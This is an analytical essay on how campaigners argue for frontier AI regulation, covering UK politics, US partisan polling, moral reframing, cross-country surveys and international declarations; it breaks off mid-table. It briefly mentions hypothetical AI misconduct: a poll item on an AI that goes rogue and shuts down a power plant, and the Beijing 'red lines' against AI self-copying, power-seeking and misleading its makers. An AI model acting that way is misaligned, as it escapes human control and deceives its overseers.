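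The government said the bill wasn't the right approach, though it was still considering narrower measures against risks to national security, according to Figueiredo (2026) in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI*. The bill's second reading, when MPs first debate its principles, was due on 13 November, but backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support. Breese (2026) reported in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* that in October the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go and which risks they should address. On 19 October the government proposed its own amendment to the cybersecurity bill to help it learn how AI security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

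MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee asked for much more, and gave largely prudential reasons. They wanted a regulator that could pause dangerous training, delay or forbid a release, and suspend a service. The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security* reports that the committee started from an estimate that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years, and argued that businesses would adopt AI more confidently if it were safer. The committee then listed ten gaps in Britain's safeguards, such as the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims. Legislators can evidently recommend strong powers without starting from extinction. Still, ControlAI's supporters could argue that two years of talking about extinction had made such powers seem moderate.

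On 30 November, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that "AI capabilities could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", The Straits Times reported in *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He was quoting the government's AI Security Institute, which said it was highly uncertain. A year earlier, the minister Kanishka Narayan had said in a written answer to Parliament only that superintelligence was a possibility to take seriously.

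10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for the international agreement Burnham proposed: people can tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers are open about risks, independent experts can check developers' work, and AI serves the public good. The aims do not include a ban on superintelligence.

ControlAI had briefed the prime minister's office by May 2026, but Burnham didn't take office until July. The reasons he gave were the institute's letter, his conversations with the heads of AI companies, and a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which he said had used AI. We can't tell how much the campaign contributed to his change of emphasis. He did use the same approach as García Martínez's opening, reporting experts' conclusions without trying to prove them himself.

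### Whether the message should change with the audience

Campaigners who share the same view of the danger differ on how openly to lead with it. Seismic favours mobilising people through everyday harms, and its test of messages ranked jobs first and extinction last. ControlAI tells everyone about extinction, "without mincing words", as Andrea puts it.

The best argument for Seismic's approach is that people act on what affects their own lives, and legislators pay attention to constituents who act. A campaigner who talks to parents about chatbots isn't deceiving them if she believes chatbots harm children and independent tests would help, even if something else worries her more. The tests could also identify systems that are more dangerous, whatever people's reasons for supporting them.

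ControlAI's experience with the public offers some support for this view. Lgonza reports that the group's British subscribers sent more than 10,000 emails and estimates that these directly produced only five to ten signatures. Seismic could argue that a larger number of angry parents would have had more effect. But emails of any kind may be a poor way to win signatures, and nobody has compared emails about extinction with emails about children.

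ControlAI's best argument for giving every party the same message is that it preserves trust. García Martínez argues that legislators talk to each other, so a campaigner who changes her message to please one party will be found out and lose their trust. Her rule is "Don't make arguments others can't repeat." She also found that a lawmaker's background, such as training in computer science, affected meetings more than party did, so she saw little to gain from tailoring messages to parties.

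Andrea adds that only governments that really understand the danger will make the sacrifices needed to prevent superintelligence. A legislator who joined out of concern about chatbots could vote for an age limit and think nothing more was needed. If ControlAI had listened to the staffers who said nobody would sign, it would have removed the word "extinction" and never learned that they were wrong.

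García Martínez says that the more she cares about an idea, the more evidence she needs before she will change it. This rule stopped her from giving up after a few discouraging remarks, but a campaigner who followed it with a worse message would take a long time to notice that the message was failing.

In practice the two approaches are closer than they sound. García Martínez chooses explanations and examples to suit each listener, and ControlAI's bill emphasises security. Luciana Berger, a peer who leads the campaign in the Lords, complained to Ahmed that Britain depends on American and Chinese AI, and said success would include serious investment in British AI. None of this is dishonest, because the same speaker could say all of it to any audience. A campaign about jobs can be honest in the same way, provided the speaker answers truthfully when asked what she fears most.

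Candour also applies to how a campaign describes its supporters. Lgonza says the 125 signed a statement "recognising AI extinction risk", but the statement only reports that other people have warned of one. Many of them signed a call for binding regulation, and ControlAI then moved its conversations on to prohibition. This raises much the same objection as recruiting people through everyday harms, since a parliamentarian who agreed to a mild request may find she has joined a campaign for a drastic one. The 70 or so who wrote to Burnham in September did at least know they were asking for a ban.

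## Keeping support across political parties

Majorities in both main American parties want more regulation of AI, but the majority is larger among Democrats. In the June–July 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center, 80 percent of Democrats, 61 percent of independents and 58 percent of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI. In the spring, the figures were 77, 61 and 53 percent. The five-point rise among Republicans could easily be due to chance.

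This question probably exaggerates the gap between the parties, because respondents had to judge what "the government" had done, and Republicans ran the government in 2026. A Republican who wanted strict rules for AI could still hesitate to say that Trump's administration had done too little.

Questions that don't mention the government's record show smaller partisan gaps. The political scientists Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues (2025) asked about strict regulation in general in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Fox News' *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (2026) reports a question that asked voters to choose between protecting the public and promoting innovation. Two other polls came from groups that want regulation. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* reports the AI Policy Institute's poll,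 and Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* (2025) reports Demand Progress's. The last two rows of the table are from a University of Maryland survey of 1,202 adults, reported in RCR Wireless' *UMD survey finds bipartisan support for AI regulation* (2025).

| Position | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | 80% | 58% |
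| The government should strictly regulate AI | 66% | 54% |
| The government should review the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% |
| Large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy | 81% | 74% |
| Protecting the public should come before innovation | 83% | 77% |
| The government should audit AI systems already in use | 78% | 82% |
| The government should certify AI systems | 81% | 84% |

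The polls differ in date and method, so small differences between rows mean little. The Maryland figures may be the most informative about a real debate, because the Program for Public Consultation (2025) told respondents about AI's economic benefits as well as concerns about it. Even so, Republicans supported both safeguards at least as strongly as Democrats did.

*How U.S. Voters Feel About AI Accelerationism* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) tested whether such views could affect votes. Toscano and Stone surveyed almost 6,200 Americans for the Institute for Family Studies, which has publicly opposed pre-emption of state AI laws. Most respondents came from five Republican states and Michigan, and the rest from a national sample. Each respondent heard that a Democratic or Republican candidate in their district held one of three positions on AI, chosen at random. Both Trump and Harris voters said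 they would be more likely to support a candidate who wanted to hold AI companies liable for harms to children.

Republicans in the 17 states where Trump did best turned against Republican candidates who supported pre-emption, but Republicans in Democratic states favoured such candidates. Toscano and Stone warn that people are poor judges of what would change their vote. The child-safety position they tested is also easy to like, and they didn't test a position on frontier AI.

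### Where the parties disagree

Democrats and Republicans disagree most clearly about the speed of AI development. In the AP-NORC poll of late September 2026, about three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans said AI was developing too fast, the Los Angeles Times reported. Republicans cared more about economic growth and competition with China, while Democrats cared more about the environment.

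Some everyday-harm arguments also divide the parties more than others. In Annenberg's summer survey, 58 percent of Democrats and 37 percent of Republicans expected AI to harm the environment, a gap of 21 points. The gap was 16 points for jobs (66 and 50 percent) and nine for children's safety online (66 and 57 percent). Someone who wants votes from both parties therefore has a reason to raise children's safety before the environment.

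Trust in government depends partly on who is governing. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) reports that Democrats have become more doubtful than Republicans that the government can regulate AI effectively. In a January poll, 63 percent of voters lacked confidence in federal regulation of AI, but 57 percent of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement had confidence in it, according to Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026). The prudential argument relies on an unstated premise that a government rule would work. Democrats now have more reason to dispute that premise, and Republicans may too after the next change of president.

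### What divided state legislators

Jacobson and colleagues studied how AI became a partisan issue in American states. They identify four things that can trigger a split: the problem a bill is meant to solve, the kind of rule it imposes, who speaks for or against it, and its policy area. They traced these triggers through laws passed between 2019 and 2022.

| Debate | What supporters proposed | Outcome |
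|---|---|---|
| Idaho, 2019: software that estimates a defendant's risk before trial | Proof that the software is free of bias, later replaced by public access to its workings | Unanimous support after the change |
| Illinois, 2019: AI that reviews job interviews | Employers must tell applicants and get their consent | Support from both parties |
| Illinois, 2021: the same law | Some employers must also report applicants' race | Some Republicans opposed |
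| Colorado, 2021: insurance prices | Insurers must test for discrimination | Party-line vote |
| Colorado, 2022: facial recognition | Police and public schools must pause purchases | Republicans divided |

In Idaho, supporters first argued that the courts' risk-scoring software could hide racial bias. A legislator on the committee denied that such bias existed, and a defence lawyers' group called it a theoretical problem. The Republican sponsor, Greg Chaney, then concentrated on secrecy, saying that the state needed "to see inside the black box". The final law gave companies no exemption for trade secrets, which is a lot for a Republican legislature to ask of business. It helped that the bail industry wanted the law, since bail companies lose customers when courts use risk scores to release people without bail.

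The strictness of a rule doesn't explain every party split. Colorado's insurance law only required companies to test themselves and report the results, with no enforcement, yet every Republican opposed it. A year later, some Republicans voted for an outright pause on buying facial recognition. But the pause restricted public bodies instead of private companies, and six academics testified for it while only two witnesses opposed it. Twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups had supported the insurance bill, ten insurance associations had opposed it, and no academics were present. The two debates differed in so many ways that we can't tell which difference won over those Republicans.

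Legislators' survey answers suggest which arguments each party accepts. Majorities of both parties supported privacy legislation and considered AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. Both were willing to hear academics on specific questions. Republicans gave much more weight to private companies than Democrats did, while Democrats gave much more weight to academics in general and to international bodies. When asked how government should oversee AI, 67 percent of Democrats and 38 percent of Republicans preferred formal regulation to a looser approach.

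Claims that the parties agree are uncertain because only about 2 percent of the legislators contacted took part, including roughly 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans. A comparison of groups that small can reliably detect only differences of about 26 points or more. Jacobson and colleagues report "no significant differences" on whether to start regulating now, but the parties could still have been 15 points apart.

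Legislators may also be more divided than their voters. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) found that large majorities of voters in both parties favoured a federal agency for AI, based on surveys in 11 competitive states and 28 competitive congressional districts. In the 2021–22 survey of legislators, support for increasing the government's AI expertise was 31 points lower among Republicans than among Democrats.

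None of these laws dealt with frontier AI, and all passed before ChatGPT came out. Still, they suggest that a rule requiring companies to publish their test results would divide legislators less than one that lets officials block a release. Jacobson and colleagues warn that agreement on mild rules may not last. A Republican may accept a notice to job applicants because it implies that AI hiring is legitimate, while a Democrat may accept it as a first step towards something tougher. They then disagree over the second bill, as legislators did in Illinois.

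### Arguing in the other side's values

Chaney kept much of his bill by giving his colleagues a reason they already accepted. Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer study a related technique, moral reframing, which means arguing for a policy using its opponents' values. They draw on research suggesting that liberals mostly judge right and wrong by harm and fairness, while conservatives give more weight to loyalty, authority and purity.

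Few people appeal to the other side's values without prompting. In *From Gulf to Bridge* (2015), Feinberg and Willer asked liberals to write an argument that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage. Only 9 percent appealed to conservative values, while 69 percent wrote about fairness or equality. Among conservatives arguing for English as the official language, 8 percent appealed to liberal values. In further experiments, arguments reframed to fit the audience's values were usually more persuasive. For example, conservatives supported universal health care more after reading an argument that uninsured people spread disease, which appeals to purity.

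Later results are mixed. In *Resolving the Progressive Paradox*, Voelkel and Willer ran two experiments with 4,138 Americans. A candidate with a left-wing economic programme won more support from conservatives and moderates by presenting it in terms of patriotism, family and tradition, and lost none among liberals. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science*, Vlasceanu and colleagues (2024) tested 11 ways of promoting climate action on 59,440 people in 63 countries. One appealed to loyalty, authority and purity, but it wasn't the most effective on any outcome. Effects were small and mostly limited to people who weren't climate sceptics, whereas reframing is supposed to win over sceptics.

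In a British experiment, adding a few words to a question about AI affected supporters of different parties very differently. The UK Compass study, *What the UK public thinks about AI*, asked respondents how important it was for Britain to develop its own AI. A third saw only that question. For another third it continued "rather than relying on technologies from the United States", and for the rest "before China does". The table shows how many answered "extremely" or "very" important, by the party they intended to vote for.

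| Voters | Neutral | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 53% | 63% | 55% |
| Green (left-wing, environmentalist) | 37% | 57% | 34% |
| Reform UK (right-wing, populist) | 53% | 57% | 69% |

The study's conclusion that naming the wrong rival "backfires" is too strong. If Greens made up 16 percent of each group, only about 150 of them saw each version, so their three-point drop is well within the margin of error. The 20-point rise for Greens and 16-point rise for Reform voters are harder to attribute to chance. However, the question was about building AI, and someone who wants to beat China may prefer to do so without safety tests.

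### One safeguard, three arguments

A supporter of outside testing for frontier systems could reframe the case in at least three ways.

> *Child protection*: A company shouldn't release a powerful AI system to millions of families until someone independent has checked what it will say to a child.

> *National security*: An AI system that can help a terrorist or shut down a power station threatens the country. Independent experts should test it before our enemies do.

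> *Corporate power*: A handful of rich companies shouldn't get to decide what risks the rest of us take. Someone who doesn't work for them should check their systems.

Nobody seems to have tested these three arguments against each other for the same law. The closest evidence comes from Toscano and Stone, who asked voters about major fines for AI makers. Support for a fine was 70 percent if an AI talked a depressed teenager into suicide, 70 percent if it gave instructions to a terrorist, and 69 percent if it went rogue and shut down a power plant. Support was mostly somewhat higher in the six states surveyed in depth. A campaigner in a Republican state therefore doesn't have to avoid security and focus on children for fear that security is too abstract. But these fines would come after a disaster, and people may feel differently about tests that delay a product.

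The national security argument also has a weakness in the United States, where opponents of regulation use it too. They say safety rules would let China win the AI race, which Republican voters care about more than other voters do. A supporter who opens with national security has to explain why an untested system endangers the country more than a delayed one.

Reframing can also lose a campaign support on its own side. One of the UK Compass messages called for workers to have a say over AI, and began with a patriotic appeal to British workers. The group the Compass calls Alarmed Populists gave the message 79 out of 100, but Hopeful Regulators, who lean centre-left, gave it 70. In two focus groups of mostly professional people, five of nine participants independently objected to the opening. One warned that this was the kind of language Reform "would use, and use better". Another suggested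 keeping the argument about jobs but replacing the patriotism with references to workers in hospitals, warehouses and classrooms.

### Whether "billionaires" unite left and right

UK Compass recommends the argument from corporate power because, it says, reining in billionaires is the only frame it tested that appeals to both Green and Reform voters. Diffusion.Au and CPS Insights, which ran the study, also advise campaigners and funders on promoting AI regulation, so they have an interest in finding a message that works. Their survey looks sound. YouGov collected the answers in late 2025, and the weighted sample included 2,774 adults.

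The survey question doesn't fully support the recommendation. Respondents chose between reining in "the unchecked power of billionaires" and supporting business and engineers to drive growth. The billionaire option won among Green voters by 90 percent to 6 and among Reform voters by 55 to 34, while Conservatives split 47 to 49. But the question didn't mention AI, so the result shows that many Green and Reform voters dislike billionaires' power, not that criticising that power makes either group more favourable to an AI law. Only a survey experiment could show whether it does.

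Other results from the same study suggest that "only" is too strong. Two arguments for regulation, one about wealth and one about an AI takeover, both easily beat a pro-innovation reply, and the takeover argument did slightly better with the most populist groups. A plain proposal for an independent regulator that could switch off unsafe systems gained support in all six of the study's attitude groups. The American polls also give the corporate-power argument some support, since large majorities of both parties told Demand Progress that big technology companies have too much influence over AI policy.

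### Do fewer premises prevent a split?

Even a short argument can divide the parties if one of its premises belongs to an old quarrel between them. "Insurers shouldn't charge people more because of their race" led to a party-line vote in Colorado because legislators were reacting to such a premise. The state debates therefore don't fit the theory that disputed premises cause polarisation, since short arguments would then divide the parties least.

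Claims that rest heavily on theory have also divided Democrats and Republicans less than regulation has. In an April 2025 survey by Eichen and colleagues, 60 percent of Democrats and 53 percent of Republicans believed AI would threaten the future of humanity. That seven-point gap is smaller than the survey's 12-point gap on strict regulation.

Such agreement may not last. In YouGov's polls about AI ending humanity, a gap between liberals and conservatives opened only after 2023. The claim's premises stayed the same, so something other than the number of premises must have divided people.

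An argument with few premises may still help, because a hostile politician has fewer claims to attack. The small gaps on audits and certification are consistent with this, but those polls measured support for rules, which people may have favored or opposed for many reasons. A fair test would be to give Republicans and Democrats either the prudential or the theory-heavy argument, tell half of each group that their party's leader opposes the law, and see which argument keeps more support.

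### When a party's leader takes a side

People often use a leader's position as a shortcut for forming their own. In *Party over Policy* (2003), Geoffrey Cohen showed students a generous or a strict welfare programme and told some of them which party supported it. Those students mostly followed their party, even when it backed the programme they would otherwise have disliked.

Arguments can still persuade people when their party's leader takes the other side. In *Partisans' Receptivity to Persuasive Messaging Is Undiminished by Countervailing Party Leader Cues* (2023), Tappin, Berinsky and Rand tested 48 messages on 24 issues with 4,531 Americans. Learning that Trump or Biden opposed the message's position often moved his supporters more than the message did, but the message still persuaded them about as much as it did when they weren't told his position.

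Suppose 75 percent of Democrats and 65 percent of Republicans support outside testing, and a good argument adds four points in each party. If Trump then opposes the law and this lowers support by 12 points among Republicans only, support ends at 79 percent among Democrats and 57 percent among Republicans. The gap has grown from 10 to 22 points even though the argument worked equally well in both parties.

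By mid-September 2026, Trump had said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, Axios reported. On 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. Yet in an AP-NORC poll late that month, about half of Republicans still said AI was developing too fast, and most still wanted the government to keep it under human control. Two-thirds of all Americans disapproved of how Trump was handling AI.

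The poll shows that concern about AI hadn't become a purely Democratic position despite Trump's opposition. A single poll can't show whether his statements changed Republicans' minds, because more of them might have said "too fast" if he had kept quiet. Most Republicans also still wanted more regulation in Annenberg's summer survey, months after Trump had ordered his advisers to prepare a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

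Trump opposed a slowdown, though, and slowing AI down is a different demand from testing it. Republicans can agree with him about the race with China and still support audits. That would be harder if he specifically attacked outside testing. Few Americans in the AP-NORC poll thought either party was better at handling AI, so a Republican leader who supported a testing law might still make it look like a Republican idea.

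## Carrying the argument across countries and cultures

A law in one country can't stop a company in another from building the same AI system, so many supporters of regulation also want international rules. When they claim that the world agrees with them, they may mean that people in different countries share their concerns, that the same message would persuade them all, or that governments could sign the same text. Each of these claims needs its own evidence, because two populations can share a fear and still respond to different arguments, and governments often sign texts that few of their citizens have heard of.

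### How far the worry extends

The widest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), a survey in 25 countries. According to IT-Online, a median of 34 percent of adults across those countries were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, 42 percent were equally concerned and excited, and 16 percent were mainly excited.

Concern about AI differed widely between countries. According to New Space Economy's *What Does the World Think About Artificial Intelligence* (2025), half of Americans and Italians and 48 percent of Brazilians were mainly concerned, compared with 19 percent of Indians and 16 percent of South Koreans. The gap doesn't follow wealth, since South Korea is much richer than Brazil.

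Worry may have spread since then. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found that nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, the largest rise in any country surveyed, while excitement rose by two points. Zhang and Johnson's *AI becomes a top global concern* describes a 2026 poll of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, including Indonesia, Nigeria and Vietnam. Just over a third ranked AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and geopolitical rivalry.

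China shows why surveys should measure worry about AI separately from support for regulating it. In a United Nations survey of 21 countries, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said they trust AI, according to The Star's *Study* (2025). In Corvino and Li's *Survey* (2024), 80 percent of 1,028 students at two elite Beijing universities expected AI to do more good than harm. Yet China was among the countries with the strongest support for regulation in Lundgren and Tallberg's *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which asked 14,239 people in seven countries whether AI requires regulation. Agreement was highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa, though still well above the midpoint of the scale there.

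Chinese respondents may trust AI partly because they expect the state to control it. They may also hesitate to contradict their government, which regulates AI. Either way, campaigners can't assume people must fear AI before they will support rules for it. Within countries, though, people who saw AI as risky supported regulation more.

Survey results from poorer countries call for more caution. In Pew's survey, 53 percent of Japanese adults had heard a lot about AI, compared with 12 percent of Kenyans. Lundgren and Tallberg recruited online, so their Indian and South African samples probably leave out many people who rarely use the internet. Hopes for AI also differ between countries. In a survey of young people in ten African and South Asian countries, reported by Stuff (2026), nearly 80 percent expected AI to improve their education. People who hope AI will give them their first good tutor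 may feel that calls to slow down come from people who already have one.

People in different countries give similar answers when asked what AI rules should protect. AlgoSoc's *Governments want to ease AI regulation for innovation, but do citizens agree?* (2025) describes a survey of 6,961 people in Brazil, Denmark, Japan, the Netherlands, South Africa and the United States. Respondents in every country put human rights first. Danes and the Dutch then put national security ahead of economic well-being, while respondents in the other four countries did the opposite. On average, respondents wanted governments to regulate only high-risk systems, which leaves open whether they would consider frontier AI high-risk.

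### Whether one message works everywhere

None of these surveys shows what would change people's minds. In *Preferences over AI Regulation*, Gallego and Kuo tested arguments on large samples in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States between April and August 2024. The arguments were about AI's risks, the costs of regulation, and ways to govern AI without the government. The policies addressed issues ranging from data privacy to job losses.

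All three kinds of argument could change support for many of the policies in most of the countries. Reminding people what regulation would cost lowered support the most. Opponents of regulation therefore seem to have an argument that works in very different political systems, and polls that leave out costs will exaggerate how firm support is. But an argument that works in both Germany and India can still work much better in one of them.

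Lundgren and Tallberg's study shows such differences more clearly. It included a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between proposals with randomly varied features. Each respondent saw nine pairs of proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing or warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect people from harm or to strengthen innovation. Governments or technology firms would write the rules, which would apply nationally or internationally.

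| Country | Safety or innovation | Governments or firms | International or national |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| Germany | Safety, strongly | Governments | International |
| United States | Safety, strongly | Governments | No clear preference |
| Brazil | Safety, less strongly | Firms, slightly | International |
| South Africa | Safety, less strongly | No clear preference | International |
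| India | Safety, modestly | No clear preference | International |
| China | Leaning to safety (*P* = 0.072) | Governments | National |

Across all seven countries, people chose proposals meant to protect safety about 56 percent of the time and proposals meant to promote innovation about 44 percent. The proposals' other two features made roughly a quarter as much difference.

This study comes closest to testing whether a prudential label works across cultures, because it described the same rule as serving either safety or innovation. In every country, the safety label either increased support or the estimate pointed that way, but the size of the effect varied. People with high incomes, university degrees and professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others, which matters because most negotiators belong to this group.

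Both experiments included China and India, and Lundgren and Tallberg's also included South Africa. But neither was about frontier systems or compared a prudential argument with a theory-heavy one, so we can't tell from them whether an Indian or Chinese audience would find loss of control harder to believe than an American one would.

### What governments have signed

In *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), the United States and China both accepted that frontier AI might cause a catastrophe. Later texts differ in who accepted them, what danger they name and what they leave undecided.

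| Text | Who accepted it | Danger it names | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Catastrophic harm, including from problems of control | Which systems are too dangerous, and what anyone must do about them |
| Scientists' statement, Beijing, March 2024 | Chinese and Western scientists, for themselves | Five specific abilities or behaviours | Who would enforce the limits |
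| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, without the US and Britain | Very little | How global governance would work, and national security |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 90 countries, the EU and a UN agency | None by name | Almost everything |
| US–China dialogue, September 2026 | The two governments | "Risks" and "incidents" | What counts as an incident, and what each side must report |

At Bletchley, governments agreed that the most capable models could do "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional". They also mentioned unintended problems of control, a premise from the theory-heavy argument. Their promises were much weaker. They "resolve" to cooperate and "encourage" developers to be open about their plans. The phrases "where appropriate" and "as appropriate" appear five times, and each government can decide what is appropriate. The governments shared a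 reason but did not settle on any rule, which is the reverse of Sunstein's incompletely theorised agreements, where people accept a particular rule without agreeing on why.

Scientists have been more specific. The International Dialogues on AI Safety bring together Chinese and Western researchers, including the Turing Award winners Andrew Yao and Yoshua Bengio. Participants at the Beijing meeting signed a statement of "red lines", which said that no AI system should copy or improve itself without human approval, seek undue power, help people build weapons of mass destruction, carry out serious cyberattacks on its own, or mislead its makers about whether it could do any of these things.

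Worries about self-improvement, power-seeking and deception come from the theory-heavy argument, so at least some people outside the West clearly understand that argument. But the participants were specialists who chose to attend a meeting about AI safety, and they signed as individuals. None of them had to give up a weapons programme or explain the statement to a national technology company.

By contrast, a draft of the Paris statement barely mentioned the risks of AI, Transformer's *Leaked* reported. Britain said the final text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance and didn't adequately address harder questions about national security, according to BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to see what the government disagreed with in the statement. DW reported that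 US Vice President JD Vance attacked cheap technology from authoritarian countries in his summit speech, saying that accepting it "means chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

A year later, nearly everyone signed the declaration in New Delhi. At its release, 86 countries and two international organisations had endorsed it, according to Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026). The official version, from India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), lists 92 endorsers, including Russia and Ukraine, and the United States and Iran. The text uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "risk", "harm" or "safety". Almost no government would deny its premises that AI can bring great benefits and that people everywhere should share in them.

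In September 2026, Trump and the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for warning each other of incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, which match almost word for word except in what they call the talks. The White House called them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and the Chinese State Council called them the "AI Dialogue". The White House had said that both leaders agreed to use "SI", according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026).

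The difference in names is probably harmless, but the missing definitions might cause problems. InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that the White House gave no starting date for the channel and didn't explain which incidents would justify using it or what information each side would share.

### Whether vague wording bought the signatures

The New Delhi declaration had three times as many signatories as the Bletchley declaration, but it no longer mentioned the danger. Bletchley created no obligations, so governments can't have gained the extra signatures by giving obligations up. The totals also aren't comparable, because far fewer countries attended the Bletchley summit.

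The Paris statement suggests that vague wording does not reliably attract signatures. It required little of signatories and described little danger, yet two of the most important countries in AI did not sign it, and one of them complained that it was too vague. Both had signed the Bletchley declaration, whose premises were much more disputed.

A better explanation is that governments will accept almost any premise as long as it doesn't oblige them to do anything. When a text does bind them, they limit what it covers. The Council of Europe's convention on AI, opened for signature in 2024, is legally binding, but its parties don't have to apply it to activities that protect their national security. This is one example, and it concerns human rights more than frontier systems, but it suggests that campaigners should check a treaty's exemptions before they treat its signing as a success.

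Public opinion doesn't seem to keep obligations out of international AI agreements. For *Mass Politics of Global AI Governance*, Gallego, Kuo and Raviv ran a conjoint experiment on such agreements with 45,135 people in China, Germany, India, Japan, Britain and the United States in 2024. In their preliminary results, people preferred agreements with many member countries, some form of enforcement and leadership by the United Nations. But most respondents probably hadn't considered the downsides of enforcement for their own country.

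Pew's survey suggests why people might want the UN in charge. Pew Research Center (2025) found that a median of 53 percent trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37 percent for the United States. Only about a quarter trusted China, according to The Media Line's *Global Survey Shows Wide Gaps in Public Trust Toward AI Regulation*. The same wording could therefore win less support if it came from Washington or Beijing. Reactions would vary by country, since at least six in ten people in Nigeria, Israel, India and Kenya trusted the United States.

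Vague declarations can still be useful. Britain announced its AI Safety Institute at the Bletchley summit, and three years later the prime minister quoted the renamed institute's warning about human control. A declaration can help officials justify research spending or give them a reason to meet again, but it can't require a company to delay a release.

### The argument that regulation would hand China the lead

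The Program for Public Consultation summarises the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as recommending against regulating AI because regulation would impede American dominance. This argument has four premises that listeners may dispute.

1. The rule would slow American companies enough to matter.
2. China would not slow down as well.
3. The American lead is small enough for China to overtake.
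4. A Chinese lead would be worse than the harm the rule would prevent.

The argument that regulation would let China win the AI race depends on forecasts, as does the argument about superintelligence, though people often treat the first as common sense and the second as speculation. If 70 percent of listeners accepted each of the China argument's four premises independently, only 24 percent would accept all four. Opponents of a bill still have an advantage, because a legislator who thinks China might win may decide to wait, even without being convinced that it will.

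The first premise is more plausible for some rules than for others. Publishing test results that already exist takes very little time. If the American lead were eight months, a three-month test before each release would be a serious delay, but the company could train its next system while outsiders examined the finished one. A ban on building more capable systems would use up the whole lead in eight months.

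The premise about China is too simple if it means that China doesn't regulate AI. Lundgren and Tallberg describe the Chinese approach as rapid innovation combined with risk management by the state. But China's record of regulating other things doesn't settle whether it would delay a frontier system because the system might escape control, which is what an American legislator needs to know. The former US security official Chris McGuire told a Council on Foreign Relations panel that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*.

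A better version of the argument starts from the premise that frontier AI is dangerous. If these systems could escape control, it matters a great deal who builds the most capable one first. A developer can stop to test its systems only if it is well ahead of its rivals. A law that eliminated the American lead would leave the most important safety decisions to a country whose government Americans can't vote out. Someone who fears extinction can accept this argument, so more evidence of danger won't rebut it.

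The argument's weakness is its assumption that the leader would use its lead to be cautious. American companies also race each other, so with no rule they may use up the lead without making anything safer. The argument therefore supports protecting the lead by other means, such as tighter controls on chip exports, and then requiring companies to use some of that lead for testing. It doesn't obviously support having no rule.

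An experiment in Europe shows how well the economic part of the argument works. In spring 2023, Kuo and Gallego (2023), in *Public Support for technology regulation*, surveyed about 3,500 people in each of five EU countries on six policies, such as giving workers more say over new technology. Some people read only the policy. Others also read that it would protect workers or small businesses, that it would have an economic cost, or both. The stated cost was slower growth and a less competitive country for two policies, and higher prices or worse service for the other four.

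Mentioning the cost lowered support more than mentioning who would benefit raised it. The effects added together when people read both, so support fell overall. The results were similar in all five countries. This fits the six-country finding about regulatory costs, but the rival was described only as "other countries". A message about China also appeals to military fear and national pride, which could make it more persuasive or could mainly affect people who already care about the rivalry. In a survey experiment on whether Britain should develop its own AI, adding the words "before China does" raised support among Reform voters but not among Greens.

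Supporters of regulation reply that a binding agreement would remove the disadvantage. If China had to run the same tests, American companies would not fall behind it by testing. Some Americans are open to such agreements. In the Program for Public Consultation's 2025 survey, 74 percent wanted the United States to work for a treaty banning AI weapons that fire on targets by themselves, with a UN agency to monitor and enforce it. After respondents read arguments for and against the treaty, Republicans supported it almost as much as Democrats did.

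That was a treaty on one kind of weapon, though. Lundgren and Tallberg found that Americans were indifferent between national and international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national ones. This doesn't contradict the results from Gallego and colleagues, who asked which international agreement people preferred. Chinese respondents could prefer a strong treaty to a weak one and still prefer a national law to either.

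### Why agreeing about the danger isn't enough

The US and Chinese governments already describe the danger in similar language. At the White House in September, Xi said that the two countries should "ensure that the development of AI is always under human control". *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik, says that in November Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology". This is about as much agreement on premises as a prudential argument could produce, but neither government had agreed to delay any system.

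The American and Chinese governments may each sincerely want both countries to be careful and still race, because neither knows what the other will do. Suppose the American government scores the possible outcomes as follows, and the Chinese government scores its own the same way.

| | China is careful | China races |
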